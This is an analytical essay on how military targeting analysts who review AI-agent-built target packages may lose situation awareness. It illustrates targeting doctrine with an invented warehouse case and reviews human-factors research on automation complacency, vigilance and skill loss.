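# Loss of situation awareness when targeting analysts review packages built by AI agents

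## How target packages are built, and what changes when AI agents build them

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of a task in progress: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and anticipating what comes next. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long reported that people who supervise automation tend to have less situation awareness than people who do the work by hand. Their evidence comes mostly from cockpits, control rooms and air-defense posts. The same loss could also happen in military targeting, the process of choosing what to attack and by what means. Analysts used to assemble the file on a proposed target themselves. They may now review a finished file built by AI agents, language-model systems that use software tools to carry out a sequence of steps.

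A target package is a file that identifies a target and gives the evidence, location, expected effects and restrictions that a commander needs to decide on a strike. A builder is a person who performs the steps that produce a package, and a reviewer is a person who judges the finished package. How much knowledge a reviewer lacks depends on how much a builder learns while producing the package, which is easiest to see by following one package from start to finish.

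### From candidate to approved target

US forces build packages under joint doctrine, the rules that all the services share. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) give the procedure in detail, and their *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) covers the wider targeting cycle. Newer editions have replaced both, so a deadline or a form may have changed. The sequence appears not to have changed, since the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) shows that students in August 2026 were still learning nomination and review, vetting, validation and prioritization.

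Suppose an enemy fires anti-ship missiles from trucks along a coast, and a warehouse at the edge of a port town may be where mechanics repair the missiles' guidance units. The steps for building a target package in this example are real, but the warehouse and everything the analyst learns about it are invented.

She starts from the target system, here the missile force, and works down through its components (launchers, fuel, command posts, repair) to individual places and people. Repair looks promising, because guidance units fail often and spares are few. In an intercepted call, someone mentions units going to "the cold store". Three buildings near the launchers' garrison could fit that name: the warehouse, a fish-packing plant and a disused ice factory. A satellite image shows two long trucks in the warehouse yard, so she nominates the warehouse and opens an electronic folder for it.

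Next she establishes what the building is for. She assigns it a function code and writes short statements on what happens inside, its importance to the missile force, and what the enemy would lose, and for how long, if it stopped working. If civilians also use the building, she must record that. Two informants report crates arriving at night. When she reads both reports to the end, she notices that both men heard it from the same driver.

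She records the location by taking the coordinates of the building's center from imagery, drawing its outline and describing what sets it apart from its neighbors. (Only certified analysts may measure the exact point for a weapon to hit, normally after validation. They record the margin of error and, where classification allows, the images they used.) She sees that the image with the trucks is fourteen months old. The newest image is four months old and partly under cloud. In it, the visible half of the yard is empty, and there is a new gate on the street side.

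Next she turns to the date and source of the evidence. She must document her sources, and every written entry carries a date, but under the 2016 rules this is the date when somebody wrote or revised the entry. An entry dated this morning can rest on the fourteen-month-old image, and a reader learns this only by opening the source. Commands also limit how old the intelligence behind a target's stated function may be. Finally, she looks for anything nearby that a strike might harm. If she finds nothing, she must enter at least "none identified at this time".

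A colleague who did not work on the folder checks that it is complete, and the warehouse becomes a candidate target. It can then go to vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind it is accurate. The command asks four agencies to vote: the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. They consider nine elements, including identification, location, function, significance and sourcing. Each agency judges the folder from its own kind of intelligence and may concur, concur with comments, disagree or abstain. Nobody may alter the intelligence during the session. The routine deadline is ten working days for about twenty candidates, or 48 hours when a command can justify the urgency.

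The two documents differ on how much vetting matters. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff allowed commanders to skip it but warned that doing so "may significantly increase the commander's operational risk". They also exempted units and equipment with a plainly military function that year. Two years later they called vetting optional and advised against requiring it for every target, because the agencies could not keep up. They wanted it for targets at high risk of mischaracterization or with possible civilian use. The warehouse ought to qualify, but somebody has to recognize it as that kind of target, and the person who saw the new gate is best placed to do so.

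The next step is validation, a check that the target serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A legal adviser makes a recommendation, and a designated authority, often a senior officer, decides. Until then, the warehouse is formally only a candidate. The authority may attach restrictions, such as a ban on daytime strikes. Planners then match weapons to the target and estimate the harm to civilians, and the commander approves a ranked list of targets for engagement.

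### What stays with the builder

By this point the folder on the warehouse is complete, and every entry in it is true. The analyst still knows several things that a reader of the entries would not:

- The two informant reports come down to one driver.
- The ice factory was a close second. She ruled it out because its doors looked too low for the trucks, a height she had estimated from shadows.
- Trucks appear in a single old image, and the latest view shows half a yard with nothing in it.
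- The new gate made her wonder about a new tenant. She searched for a business at that address and found none.
- "None identified at this time" stands for twenty minutes with a map that nobody had updated in years.

An analyst building a target package can record her doubts in it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff provide a field for intelligence gaps, a field for analytical comments and a confidence setting for each entry. But they do not require either field for vetting, and if the analyst forgets to set the confidence, the database fills in "Truth Cannot Be Judged". A busy analyst can therefore meet the standard without recording her doubts.

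Their own sample folder gives two conflicting locations for an imaginary communications site. One entry puts the site about 37 kilometers west-northwest of "Main City"; another, under the same identification number, puts it 32.7 kilometers north-northeast. Anyone who had plotted the site on a map would have noticed the mismatch, but someone reading one entry at a time could easily miss it. The folder is a teaching sample and proves nothing about real folders.

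### The same folder from agents

When AI agents do the job, an officer asks for repair sites that serve the missile force. The agents search the databases and pull the intercept, both informant reports and the images. They then settle on the warehouse, write the entries and attach the sources. The analyst opens a finished folder that could match, word for word, the one she would have built herself.

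The analyst's remaining task is to read the finished package and decide whether it should go forward. She no longer searches for candidates or compares the three buildings, and she reads the full reports and pages through the images only if she decides to open them. She also no longer takes the coordinates, writes the statements on function and expected effect, sets the confidence levels or checks the neighborhood for civilians. People still handle vetting, legal advice, validation and approval.

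Agencies that vote on a target have always judged a file that somebody else made. With AI agents, the chain may no longer include a person who built the file. Under existing doctrine, the target folder has a field for the author's name and telephone number so that a reader with doubts can call. If an agent built the package, a lawyer who called would reach someone who had only read the same folder.

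The analyst leaves no record of why she dropped the ice factory, whereas an agent can log every search and every rejected option, although a reviewer may not open the log. An agent might also flag the shared driver, which a tired person could overlook.

### Measuring situation awareness

The engineer Mica Endsley gave the standard account of situation awareness in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), which divides it into three levels. At the first level, a reviewer perceives the facts, such as that the trucks are in an old image and the yard now looks empty. At the second, the reviewer understands that these facts mean the workshop may have moved. At the third, the reviewer anticipates that a strike next week might hit an empty building or a new tenant. Each level depends on the one before it, so a reviewer who never learns the age of the image is unlikely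 to anticipate either outcome.

To measure situation awareness, experimenters put people in a simulator, then freeze it and blank the screens at moments the participants cannot predict. The participants answer questions such as where the nearest aircraft is, what it is doing and where it will be in two minutes, and the experimenters score the answers against what the simulator had computed. Endsley called this the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. Its main advantage is that it does not rely on people's own opinion of how well informed they are. Critics object that it tests memory, since a competent operator may know where to find a figure without remembering it. Endsley replied partly by citing trials in which pilots could still report what they knew five or six minutes into a freeze.

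The objection has more force in targeting, where the reviewer can consult the folder throughout the review. A fair test would have to ask the reviewer of the warehouse about facts she can look up in the folder, such as the age of the image, and facts that may be missing from it, such as the presence of the ice factory. If the folder has no entry for the ice factory, seeing the screen would not help her answer.

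A person is out of the loop when she supervises an automated task and has lost track of its state. The more familiar phrase "human in the loop" concerns authority, or whether a person has to approve before anything happens. An analyst can have the power to approve every package and still be out of the loop in the first sense.

### Which work the machine takes over

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), split the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can do some or all of the work in each stage, so the degree of automation depends on both how many stages it covers and how fully it covers each. The steps for the warehouse fit these stages roughly as follows.

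| Step | Stage | Who does it once agents build the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a candidate | Gathering information, then analyzing it | Agents |
| Establishing what it is and does | Analyzing information | Agents |
| Fixing its location | Gathering information | Agents; certified analysts measure the exact aimpoint |
| Checking date and source | Analyzing information | Agents; the analyst too, if she opens the sources |
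| Vetting | Analyzing information a second time | Intelligence agencies |
| Legal validation | Choosing an action | Legal adviser and validating authority |
| Approval | Choosing an action | Commander |
| Strike | Carrying out the action | Armed forces |

The boundaries are less firm than they look in a table. Picking the warehouse over the ice factory is analysis, but it also means the commander will never be asked about the ice factory.

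As of late 2026 the system in use is Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It had reached every combatant command by March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The think tank CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a shared map that drew on 179 data sources at one command in 2024. Image-recognition models mark possible targets on the map, and people check the labels. The software also ranks the aircraft or other weapons available for a strike, and a user can order the strike from the same screen. Maven therefore covers all four stages, the first most fully. Language models, added later, answer questions in plain English, analyze uploaded documents and run assistants that users can set up themselves.

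Agent Network is a separate project, and the public record mostly describes plans for it. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reported the announcement in June 2026, saying that agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders. The Pentagon added that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". In the Department of War release, its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described the network as still being built ("we are building an interoperable network of AI agents"). Presenting options belongs to the third stage, even if a person makes the choice, because a commander chooses among the options on the screen. Neither CSIS's account of Maven nor Defense One's account of Agent Network describes agents that complete a whole target folder.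 The agent-built warehouse folder combines functions that the two accounts describe separately.

The best-known figure for Maven's staff savings comes from exercises in which the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the output of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) dates this to 2022, while CSIS ties it to exercises in 2023 and 2024. The figure compares an exercise with a war, and because it covers only the output of the targeting process, it does not show that the 20 understood each target as well as the 2,000 had. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigor or judgment, but its figures cover only speed and manpower.

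The pace also strains the other checks. CSIS reports that US forces, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. At twenty candidates a session, vetting 1,000 targets would take fifty sessions. That figure is only a rough guide to the load, because many of the targets had probably been on lists for years and others would have been launchers or radars that need no vetting.

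Analysts have good reason to welcome agents that build packages for them. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. Those figures are surely rough, but if they are even half right, agents could free most of an analyst's day for analysis. However, the analyst in the example learned about the driver, the cloud and the gate while gathering the data, and a command that has cut its cell from 2,000 people to 20 may well use the hours it saves to produce more packages.

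## Why people who monitor a task lose track of it

The analyst who built the warehouse folder by hand learned about the shared driver only because she had to read both informants' reports. Human-factors researchers have several explanations for why people know more about work they do than work they watch. Endsley's *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a set of slides for the Royal Aeronautical Society, lists passive processing, failing vigilance, changed feedback and complacency, which means checking automation less often than its real failure rate warrants. The explanations call for different remedies, so it matters which one caused a reviewer to miss something.

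Most of the research concerns people who watch a machine run. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, also described a role they called the passive information processor, in which someone follows what another person or a computer has done and accepts or rejects it. That is close to the job of reviewing a finished package, where there are no changing readings to watch.

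### Reading a conclusion instead of working it out

An analyst who builds a package has to choose the warehouse over the ice factory herself. She recalls what she knows about each building, compares them and commits to an answer, and this links the facts in her memory. A reviewer can understand the sentence "guidance units are repaired here" without doing any of that. She forms fewer links between the facts, so an empty yard in a later image is less likely to remind her of anything.

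People remember a word better if they produce it themselves, for instance by completing a fragment, than if they read it. Psychologists call this the generation effect. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites a related finding, that people remember data better the more they have processed it for meaning. Bainbridge, who wrote mainly about process plants, argued that operators remember the results of their own predictions and decisions more than the raw readings, and that they need those results for their next decision. This knowledge takes time to build up, so operators of manual plants would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

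An experimenter could test this explanation by giving two analysts the same sources and an hour each, having one build the folder while the other reads a finished copy, and then questioning both. (Endsley and Kiris ran an early experiment on a similar idea in 1995.) If the explanation is right, the builder should do better, especially on questions about what the facts mean together. If the reader does as well, passive reading is not the problem. In the warehouse case, the reviewer could find the date of the old image if asked, but she would be slower to see that an old image, an empty yard and a new gate may mean that the workshop has moved.

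This evidence should be read with caution. Lists of words are very different from a target folder, and a reviewer has less to remember than a pilot because the folder stays open in front of her. She still has to remember the first informant's report when she reads the second, or she will not notice the driver. Better memory also doesn't guarantee better judgment. An analyst who has convinced herself to choose the warehouse may be slow to give it up, and a reader with no stake in the choice could be quicker to doubt it.

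A clearer display may not help a reviewer who reads passively, and Bainbridge suspected that it could do harm. She wondered how much operators would learn from information presented so well that they did not have to think about it, though she called this speculation. Extra time or a shorter queue would help only if the reviewer used it to work something out, for example by ranking the three buildings before seeing which one the agents had picked. Adams and Pew similarly argue in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* that staying aware requires attention and inference from pilots, so it is part of a crew's workload.

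### Watching for something that rarely happens

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for a rare event. Drawing on studies that Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Their attention drifts because looking almost never turns anything up, and the rare event happens while they aren't paying attention. Endsley's slides also cite research in which people rated the workload of monitoring as high.

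If declining vigilance is the cause, reviewers should miss more as a sitting goes on and less after a break. They would be more likely to approve the warehouse folder by mistake if it came fortieth in a shift than if it came first. If they overlook the fourteen-month-old image as often at the start of the morning as at the end, declining vigilance cannot be the cause.

Vigilance experiments resemble package review only loosely. In a typical experiment the signal is brief, and a person who looks away misses it for good, whereas the date of an image stays on the page until the reviewer moves on. A long run of packages without errors may well dull the reviewer's attention, but there is little reason to think that the specific half-hour limit applies to her.

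Reviewing fewer packages in one sitting should help, but allowing more time for each package would not help by itself, because it makes the sitting longer. Bainbridge's answer was to have an automatic alarm do the monitoring, and software could easily flag every image more than a year old. She then asked who would notice when the alarm stopped working. She also doubted that making operators keep a log would hold their attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A reviewer can likewise tick a box marked "imagery date checked" without noticing the date.

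### Looking away from automation that has been reliable

A fully alert reviewer may still leave an image unopened because the last two hundred she opened were fine. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explains this complacency by how people divide their attention. It treats complacency as overlapping with automation bias, which is following a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The reviewer has more work than time, and each check takes a few minutes and finds nothing as long as the agents are right. She therefore moves her attention to work where it makes a difference, and is no longer attending to the agents' output when they make a mistake.

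Much of this reduced checking is sensible. A reviewer who rechecked everything would repeat the agents' work, and they would save her no time. She is complacent only if she checks less than the agents' failure rate warrants, and a command that has just adopted the agents will not know that rate.

Some of the evidence comes from a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. A computer aid diagnosed faults, and participants could verify most diagnoses by opening two to four readings, much as a reviewer can open the sources behind an entry. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) summarizes two earlier studies with this kind of task. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21 percent of participants accepted it in one study and 75 percent in the other. Most of those who accepted it had not opened the readings they needed to check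 it. Skipping readings was more common among people who had never seen the aid fail. Only a minority of the participants who had checked everything accepted the wrong diagnosis.

That minority shows that opening the sources is not always enough. In their own experiments, Manzey and colleagues found signs that some people discount information that contradicts the aid, and that others look at it without taking it in. So a reviewer could miss the empty yard in at least three ways. She might never open the newest image, she might open it but assume the agents had good reason to disregard it, or she might look straight at the yard and not register that the trucks are gone.

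If this account is right, reviewers will check less as they see more clean packages in a row, and much more after they catch a mistake. Manzey and colleagues did find that an aid's failures affected people more strongly than good experience with it. If reviewers opened the same share of images regardless of the agents' record or their own workload, that would be evidence against the account.

Giving a reviewer more time or fewer packages should help, because less would compete for her attention, although she might reasonably spend the extra time on another duty. Displaying each image beside the entry that cites it would make checking easier, but it would help much less if she looks at the image of the yard and sees nothing wrong.

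### What the automation no longer shows

Automation can also remove information. When the analyst searched for a business at the warehouse's address and found none, she learned how little she knew about who was using the building. If agents run the same search and write up only what they find, the reviewer cannot learn that the search came up empty, however carefully she reads the folder.

Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller in process control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting each small drift as it happens, so nobody sees a trend until the controller can no longer compensate. Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine without the crew's knowledge, until the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet over the Pacific. Fluent writing might similarly hide weak evidence in a target folder, because agents could describe a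 building just as smoothly whether they had five independent sources or only one driver's account.

If lost feedback is the cause, a reviewer who gets the missing information back should do as well as the builder, even if she is just as tired and busy as before and has done none of the work herself. If she can see the ice factory and the failed search and still does worse, lost feedback doesn't fully explain the problem, and passive reading becomes the more likely cause. The main remedy for lost feedback is a better display. More time or a shorter queue would help only if the agents kept a log that she could open.

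Even then, the analyst might not read the log. Endsley observed that crews under time pressure are likely to ignore a paper map when the flight computer's map is more prominent, and a log behind a second tab is similarly easy to ignore. According to Bainbridge, a person can follow a computer's decisions in detail only if the computer works by methods and at a speed that the person can keep up with, even where that is technically less efficient. Otherwise, the person can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. The warehouse, with trucks and crates arriving at night, would seem acceptable whether or not the workshop had moved.

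### The hardest cases and the least practice

Bainbridge's best-known argument is that operators lose skill over years of monitoring. Designers tend to see the operator as unreliable, she wrote, so they automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, and has to step in when something goes wrong. He then needs more skill than average because the plant is behaving unusually, but automation has taken away the daily work that kept his skill up. A formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may overcorrect like a beginner and send the process swinging around its target value. His knowledge also fades, because people most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.

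She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Some operators evidently wanted to keep those skills. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual.

In targeting, agents might handle radars and missile launchers with little trouble, while the cases that most need human judgment would look like the warehouse. The first people to review agent-built packages will have built many themselves, and they will know to ask where an informant got his story. Their successors may have built only a handful on a training course. If Bainbridge's argument applies, there should be little harm at first, but former builders should increasingly catch faults that people who have only worked as reviewers miss. If the two groups still catch the same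 faults after several years, the argument does not apply to this kind of work.

A plant operator has to take over a process that keeps running, but a reviewer can send the folder back and wait. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure and do worse when they have to hurry. By that standard, an analyst with a whole day for the warehouse is in a good position, unlike one working through the first 24 hours of a war.

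A better display or an extra hour would not give the reviewer experience she never had. Fewer packages would help only if she used the time to build some by hand. Bainbridge proposed that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, and that managers who found this laughable pay for a simulator instead. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

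### Whether "loss of situation awareness" explains anything

Some researchers think the field's vocabulary hides these causes. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that passes for a scientific one. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no evidence can refute them, and that people easily apply them to situations they do not fit.

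Suppose the strike goes ahead and hits a furniture store that had moved in behind the new gate. An investigator writes that the reviewer had lost situation awareness, citing as evidence that she approved a folder whose only picture of the trucks was fourteen months old. His finding restates her mistake without explaining what caused it. The same objection can be made to the statistic in Endsley's slides that situation awareness was a major causal factor in 88 percent of the accidents associated with human error in a review of major airlines from 1989 to 1992. Anyone who reviews an accident already knows what the crew should have noticed, and in most accidents involving human error, somebody probably failed to notice something.

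Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, citing a large body of experiments. They argued that situation awareness, mental workload and trust are distinct from performance, and that researchers can measure all three through behavior, physiology and people's own ratings. They also rejected the charge that no evidence could count against these concepts. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, again separated awareness from choice and action. In the warehouse case, for example, a reviewer could know that the yard looks empty and approve the strike anyway.

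The reply is convincing for experiments but much less so for accident reports. When an experimenter freezes a task and asks questions before anything has gone wrong, the score does not depend on the outcome, so the claim that reviewers know less than builders could turn out to be false. An investigator who works backward from a crash has no such score. Even in an experiment, a low score can show that the reviewer did not know the age of the image, but not whether she was tired, busy or reading passively. Dekker and Hollnagel were right to ask for the concept to be broken into smaller parts, because a remedy has to act on one of them.

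Their complaint about stretching ideas too far also applies to targeting. "Loss" fits a pilot who knew where the aircraft was ten minutes ago and no longer does, but the reviewer never knew about the ice factory. *Broken components versus broken systems* argues that systems lose situation awareness and people do not. That comes closer to the warehouse case, because the ice factory may be in the agents' log even though nobody who decides on the strike has read it. But a commander still has to decide, and he can't use a fact in an unread log.

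Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to study what people do and rely less on guesses about their state of mind. They did not disagree with Bainbridge, and they later extended her idea of irony in *The ironies of human factors* (2025), where they argued that their field treats variation in human performance as a liability even though few of the field's solutions would work without that variation. In a trial with the warehouse folder, they would presumably record whether the reviewer opened the newest image and whether she sent the folder back. Parasuraman and colleagues would also ask her what she knew. Asking is worthwhile because a reviewer who returns the folder over a missing form has made the right decision by luck, and she may well approve it next week when the form is there.

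## Laboratory experiments on monitoring and takeover

An experimenter, unlike an accident investigator, can make automation fail at a chosen moment and compare people doing the task with people watching the automation do it. Some experimenters recorded how soon participants noticed the failure. Others asked what participants understood about the situation, or handed the task back and measured how well they did it by hand. In several experiments, people did well on one of these measures and badly on another.

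### Noticing a failure

Early experiments used tracking tasks, in which a person uses a control stick to keep a moving marker on a target. Wickens and Kessel's *Failure Detection in Dynamic Systems* (1981) compared participants steering the marker with participants watching an autopilot steer it. Occasionally the marker began to respond differently to the controls, and participants had to report the change. Those who were steering reported it sooner.

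A person who steers has more evidence than one who only watches. If she pushes the stick and the marker lags, she sees the lag and also feels her hand working harder, while a watcher has only the screen. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in a follow-up by Kessel and Wickens, participants who practiced steering before they watched the autopilot detected changes better than those who had only watched. They had apparently learned how the system ought to behave and could use that knowledge when they weren't steering. This fits Bainbridge's worry about operators who have never run a plant by hand.

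Ephrath and Young found that controlling a system can also make people worse at noticing failures. In *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures* (1981), they reported that controllers did better than monitors in a simple tracking task. In simulated landings, however, pilots were worse at detecting failures when they flew the approach by hand than when they watched the autopilot fly it. Flying an approach is much harder than steering one marker, and it probably left the pilots little attention for detecting failures. The landing result means that control doesn't always help, though Kaber and Endsley's 1997 statement that there was "much evidence" that detection depends on whether people are in control is fair. An analyst who has spent nine hours assembling a folder could likewise miss something that a fresh reader would catch.

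The tracking studies tested whether people noticed a change, not whether they could explain it or deal with it. They also used systems that respond within moments to a push on the stick. A target folder does not respond to its reader, although a database does respond to whoever is building the folder, as it did when the analyst's address search returned nothing.

Real operators usually have other work to do while they monitor. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied that situation in two experiments with 40 participants, who flew a simple computer simulation for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions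 for some participants, either about 56 percent or about 88 percent, and switched between the two rates every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes with the automation, participants whose routine had constant reliability were doing much worse than those whose routine varied in reliability. They caught 33 percent of the malfunctions the routine had missed, compared with 82 percent for the other group. In the second experiment, monitoring was the only task, and participants detected failures very well with either kind of routine.

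That second result suggests that people shift their attention away from automation that seems predictable. They missed more malfunctions only when they also had to steer and manage fuel. If boredom from watching gauges were the cause, they should also have missed more when monitoring was their only task.

A low detection rate does not by itself show that people checked too little, though Parasuraman and colleagues called it complacency. Someone could check the gauges as often as the failure rate warranted and still be looking elsewhere when a gauge moved. To show complacency, an experimenter must compare how much people check with a standard for how much is enough, an approach that Manzey and colleagues later took from Moray and Inagaki. The 1993 experiments also did not test whether participants understood the malfunctions they caught.

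Most of these studies used volunteers with a few hours of practice, but Metzger and Parasuraman, in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), tested fully qualified air traffic controllers. The controllers handled simulated traffic under "free flight", a proposed system that would give pilots more authority over their own maneuvers and separation (Wickens, in Scerbo and Mouloua, *Automation Technology and Human Performance*, 1998). An automated aid warned of conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other.

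When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and reported less workload. In a second experiment, the aid failed to point out one conflict, and controllers working without it were more likely to detect that conflict. Eye-movement recordings showed that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less, which suggests why they missed it.

Professional skill did not prevent the loss here, but one experiment cannot settle whether professionals are generally as vulnerable as students. The critical test was a single conflict, in a kind of traffic that no controller had yet handled at work. The test does resemble one problem in package review, because the aid omitted the two aircraft rather than misreporting them, much as agents might leave out the informants' shared driver.

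### Understanding a choice that the machine has made

A reviewer has to work out what a set of facts means after the agents have already drawn a conclusion from them, and seldom has to notice a change on a gauge as it happens. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports the experiment most directly relevant to this work of interpretation.

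Their participants made navigation decisions for car journeys, some of them with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a recommendation. Endsley and Kiris varied how much of the decision the program took over:

| Level of help | What the expert system did | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing | Decided and acted |
| Decision support | Recommended an option | Decided and acted |
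| Consensual | Chose an option and carried it out with the person's agreement | Agreed or refused |
| Monitored | Chose an option and carried it out unless stopped | Could veto |
| Full automation | Chose an option and carried it out | Watched |

The expert system then failed, and everybody had to make the next decisions without it. Endsley and Kiris timed those decisions and measured situation awareness, with separate questions for facts and for understanding.

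People who had relied on the expert system took longer to decide once it was gone, and the delay was associated with lower situation awareness. They could report the basic information about as well as participants who had worked by hand, but their understanding was worse, to a degree that depended on how much control they had kept.

Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, and the pattern of scores supports this. If participants had stopped looking at the screen, or if the automation had hidden information from them, they should also have known fewer of the facts. This evidence is not conclusive, because a person can look at a number long enough to repeat it without really paying attention to it. Still, the result is close to what the passive-reading explanation predicts for the warehouse.

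Accounts of the experiment differ on which level of automation harmed participants most. Endsley has usually stressed that understanding was worst under full automation and that intermediate levels preserved some of it. Manzey and colleagues report that the consensual group's performance fell most when participants returned to working by hand. Both could be right, because Endsley's claim concerns understanding and the other concerns speed after a failure. The difference matters for targeting because the consensual level is the closest to package review, in which agents choose the target and the analyst agrees or refuses. If Manzey and colleagues are right, having to give consent did not keep participants ready to decide for themselves.

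The experiment has two important limits as evidence about reviewers. First, the main effect was slower decisions, which aren't necessarily worse, and an analyst with a day to spare can tolerate some delay. Second, the expert system stopped helping altogether, so participants didn't have to discover that a recommendation was wrong. Reviewers would have to, because agents that pick the wrong building will still deliver a complete package.

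Four years later, Endsley and David Kaber got almost the opposite result for understanding in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Thirty students played a computer game in which colored boxes of different sizes drifted toward a deadline at the center of the screen. Players earned points for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the deadline. There were always too many boxes to eliminate, so players needed a strategy. The researchers split the work into monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and compared ten ways of dividing these jobs between person and computer.

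Each student played four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the experimenters froze the game three times to test situation awareness. Scores differed between levels of automation only on the questions about meaning. Students understood their priorities and progress better when the computer selected the option, alone or jointly with them, than when they selected it themselves or did everything by hand.

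The most likely reason is workload. Kaber and Endsley, who reported the same experiment in 1997, thought that players who had to monitor, plan and select had too little time left to take in the boxes. Working through the decision apparently helped people understand it in the car journeys, but decisions in the game may have come so fast that making them interfered with understanding. Thirty participants are few for a comparison of ten levels, so the exact ranking deserves little confidence, but the contrast with the earlier experiment counts against the claim that more automation always means less understanding.

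Both situations occur in targeting. An analyst who spends most of a day on one warehouse is closer to the participants planning car journeys, and she would probably understand less if agents chose between three buildings for her. In the first 24 hours of a war, her job looks more like the game. She might then have a better understanding of a folder that agents built than of one she put together herself in ten minutes.

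### Taking the task back

In the other two trials of the game, the automation failed three times without warning, and players had to work by hand for one minute each time. Players who had been carrying out actions themselves recovered best. Players recovered worst at levels that let them line up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley suggested that these players were thinking about future boxes and ignoring what was happening on the screen, including the failure.

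The best level therefore depended on the measure:

| Division of work | While the automation worked | Understanding | Recovery after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person does everything | Most boxes reached the deadline | Lower | No automation to lose |
| The person plans and selects; the computer helps carry out each action | Many boxes eliminated | Lower | Better |
| The person plans and lines up boxes; the computer processes them | Many boxes eliminated | Lower | Worse |
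| Both propose options; the computer selects and carries out | Among the fewest boxes reached the deadline | Higher | Worse |

Most surprisingly, the players in the last row understood the situation relatively well but were still slow to take over. Evidently, a person can understand what matters in a task without being ready to do it by hand within seconds. Each failure lasted only a minute, so the game measured the immediate effect of a sudden handover more than any lasting loss of skill. Taking over quickly also matters less for a reviewer, who can send a package back.

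Handing work back to people at intervals may not make up for a poor division of labor. In his dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, Kaber had thirty participants do a similar control task while watching a gauge. He varied the level of automation and the share of the session it was switched on, from none to all. The share of time had little effect on situation awareness or performance compared with the level. However, Bainbridge proposed some manual control in every shift mainly to maintain skill over years, which a laboratory session can't test.

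Manzey and colleagues looked for a loss of skill over a longer session. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students used the space-capsule simulation. The life-support system controlled oxygen, cabin pressure and three other conditions, and could break down in nine ways, such as a leaking valve or a faulty sensor. When an alarm sounded, a participant had to identify the fault, order the right repair and keep the affected system stable for the minute the repair took. The students trained for a day and passed a test before the experiment began.

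Three groups had computer aids, and a fourth worked by hand throughout. The simplest aid gave a diagnosis. The next added a list of actions, and the most automated also carried out those actions once the participant approved them. The experiment had five 40-minute blocks. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, so the researchers could measure return-to-manual performance, which is how well people do the task themselves after losing the automation.

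The aids improved diagnosis while they worked. Participants had diagnosed 81 to 87 percent of faults correctly in the first block. With help, all three aided groups reached about 100 percent, while the unaided group reached 91 percent. When the aids were gone, no group had become worse at diagnosis. Participants who had still carried out the repairs themselves were better at keeping the oxygen level in range than they had been at the start, while those with the most automated aid were slightly worse.

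The students therefore performed worse only in the part of the job they had stopped doing. The effect was small, but Manzey and colleagues warned that a few hours in a laboratory may understate what happens over months or years. The result suggests that analysts who go on reading and comparing sources may stay good at analysis but become worse at finding sources, because the agents now do the searching.

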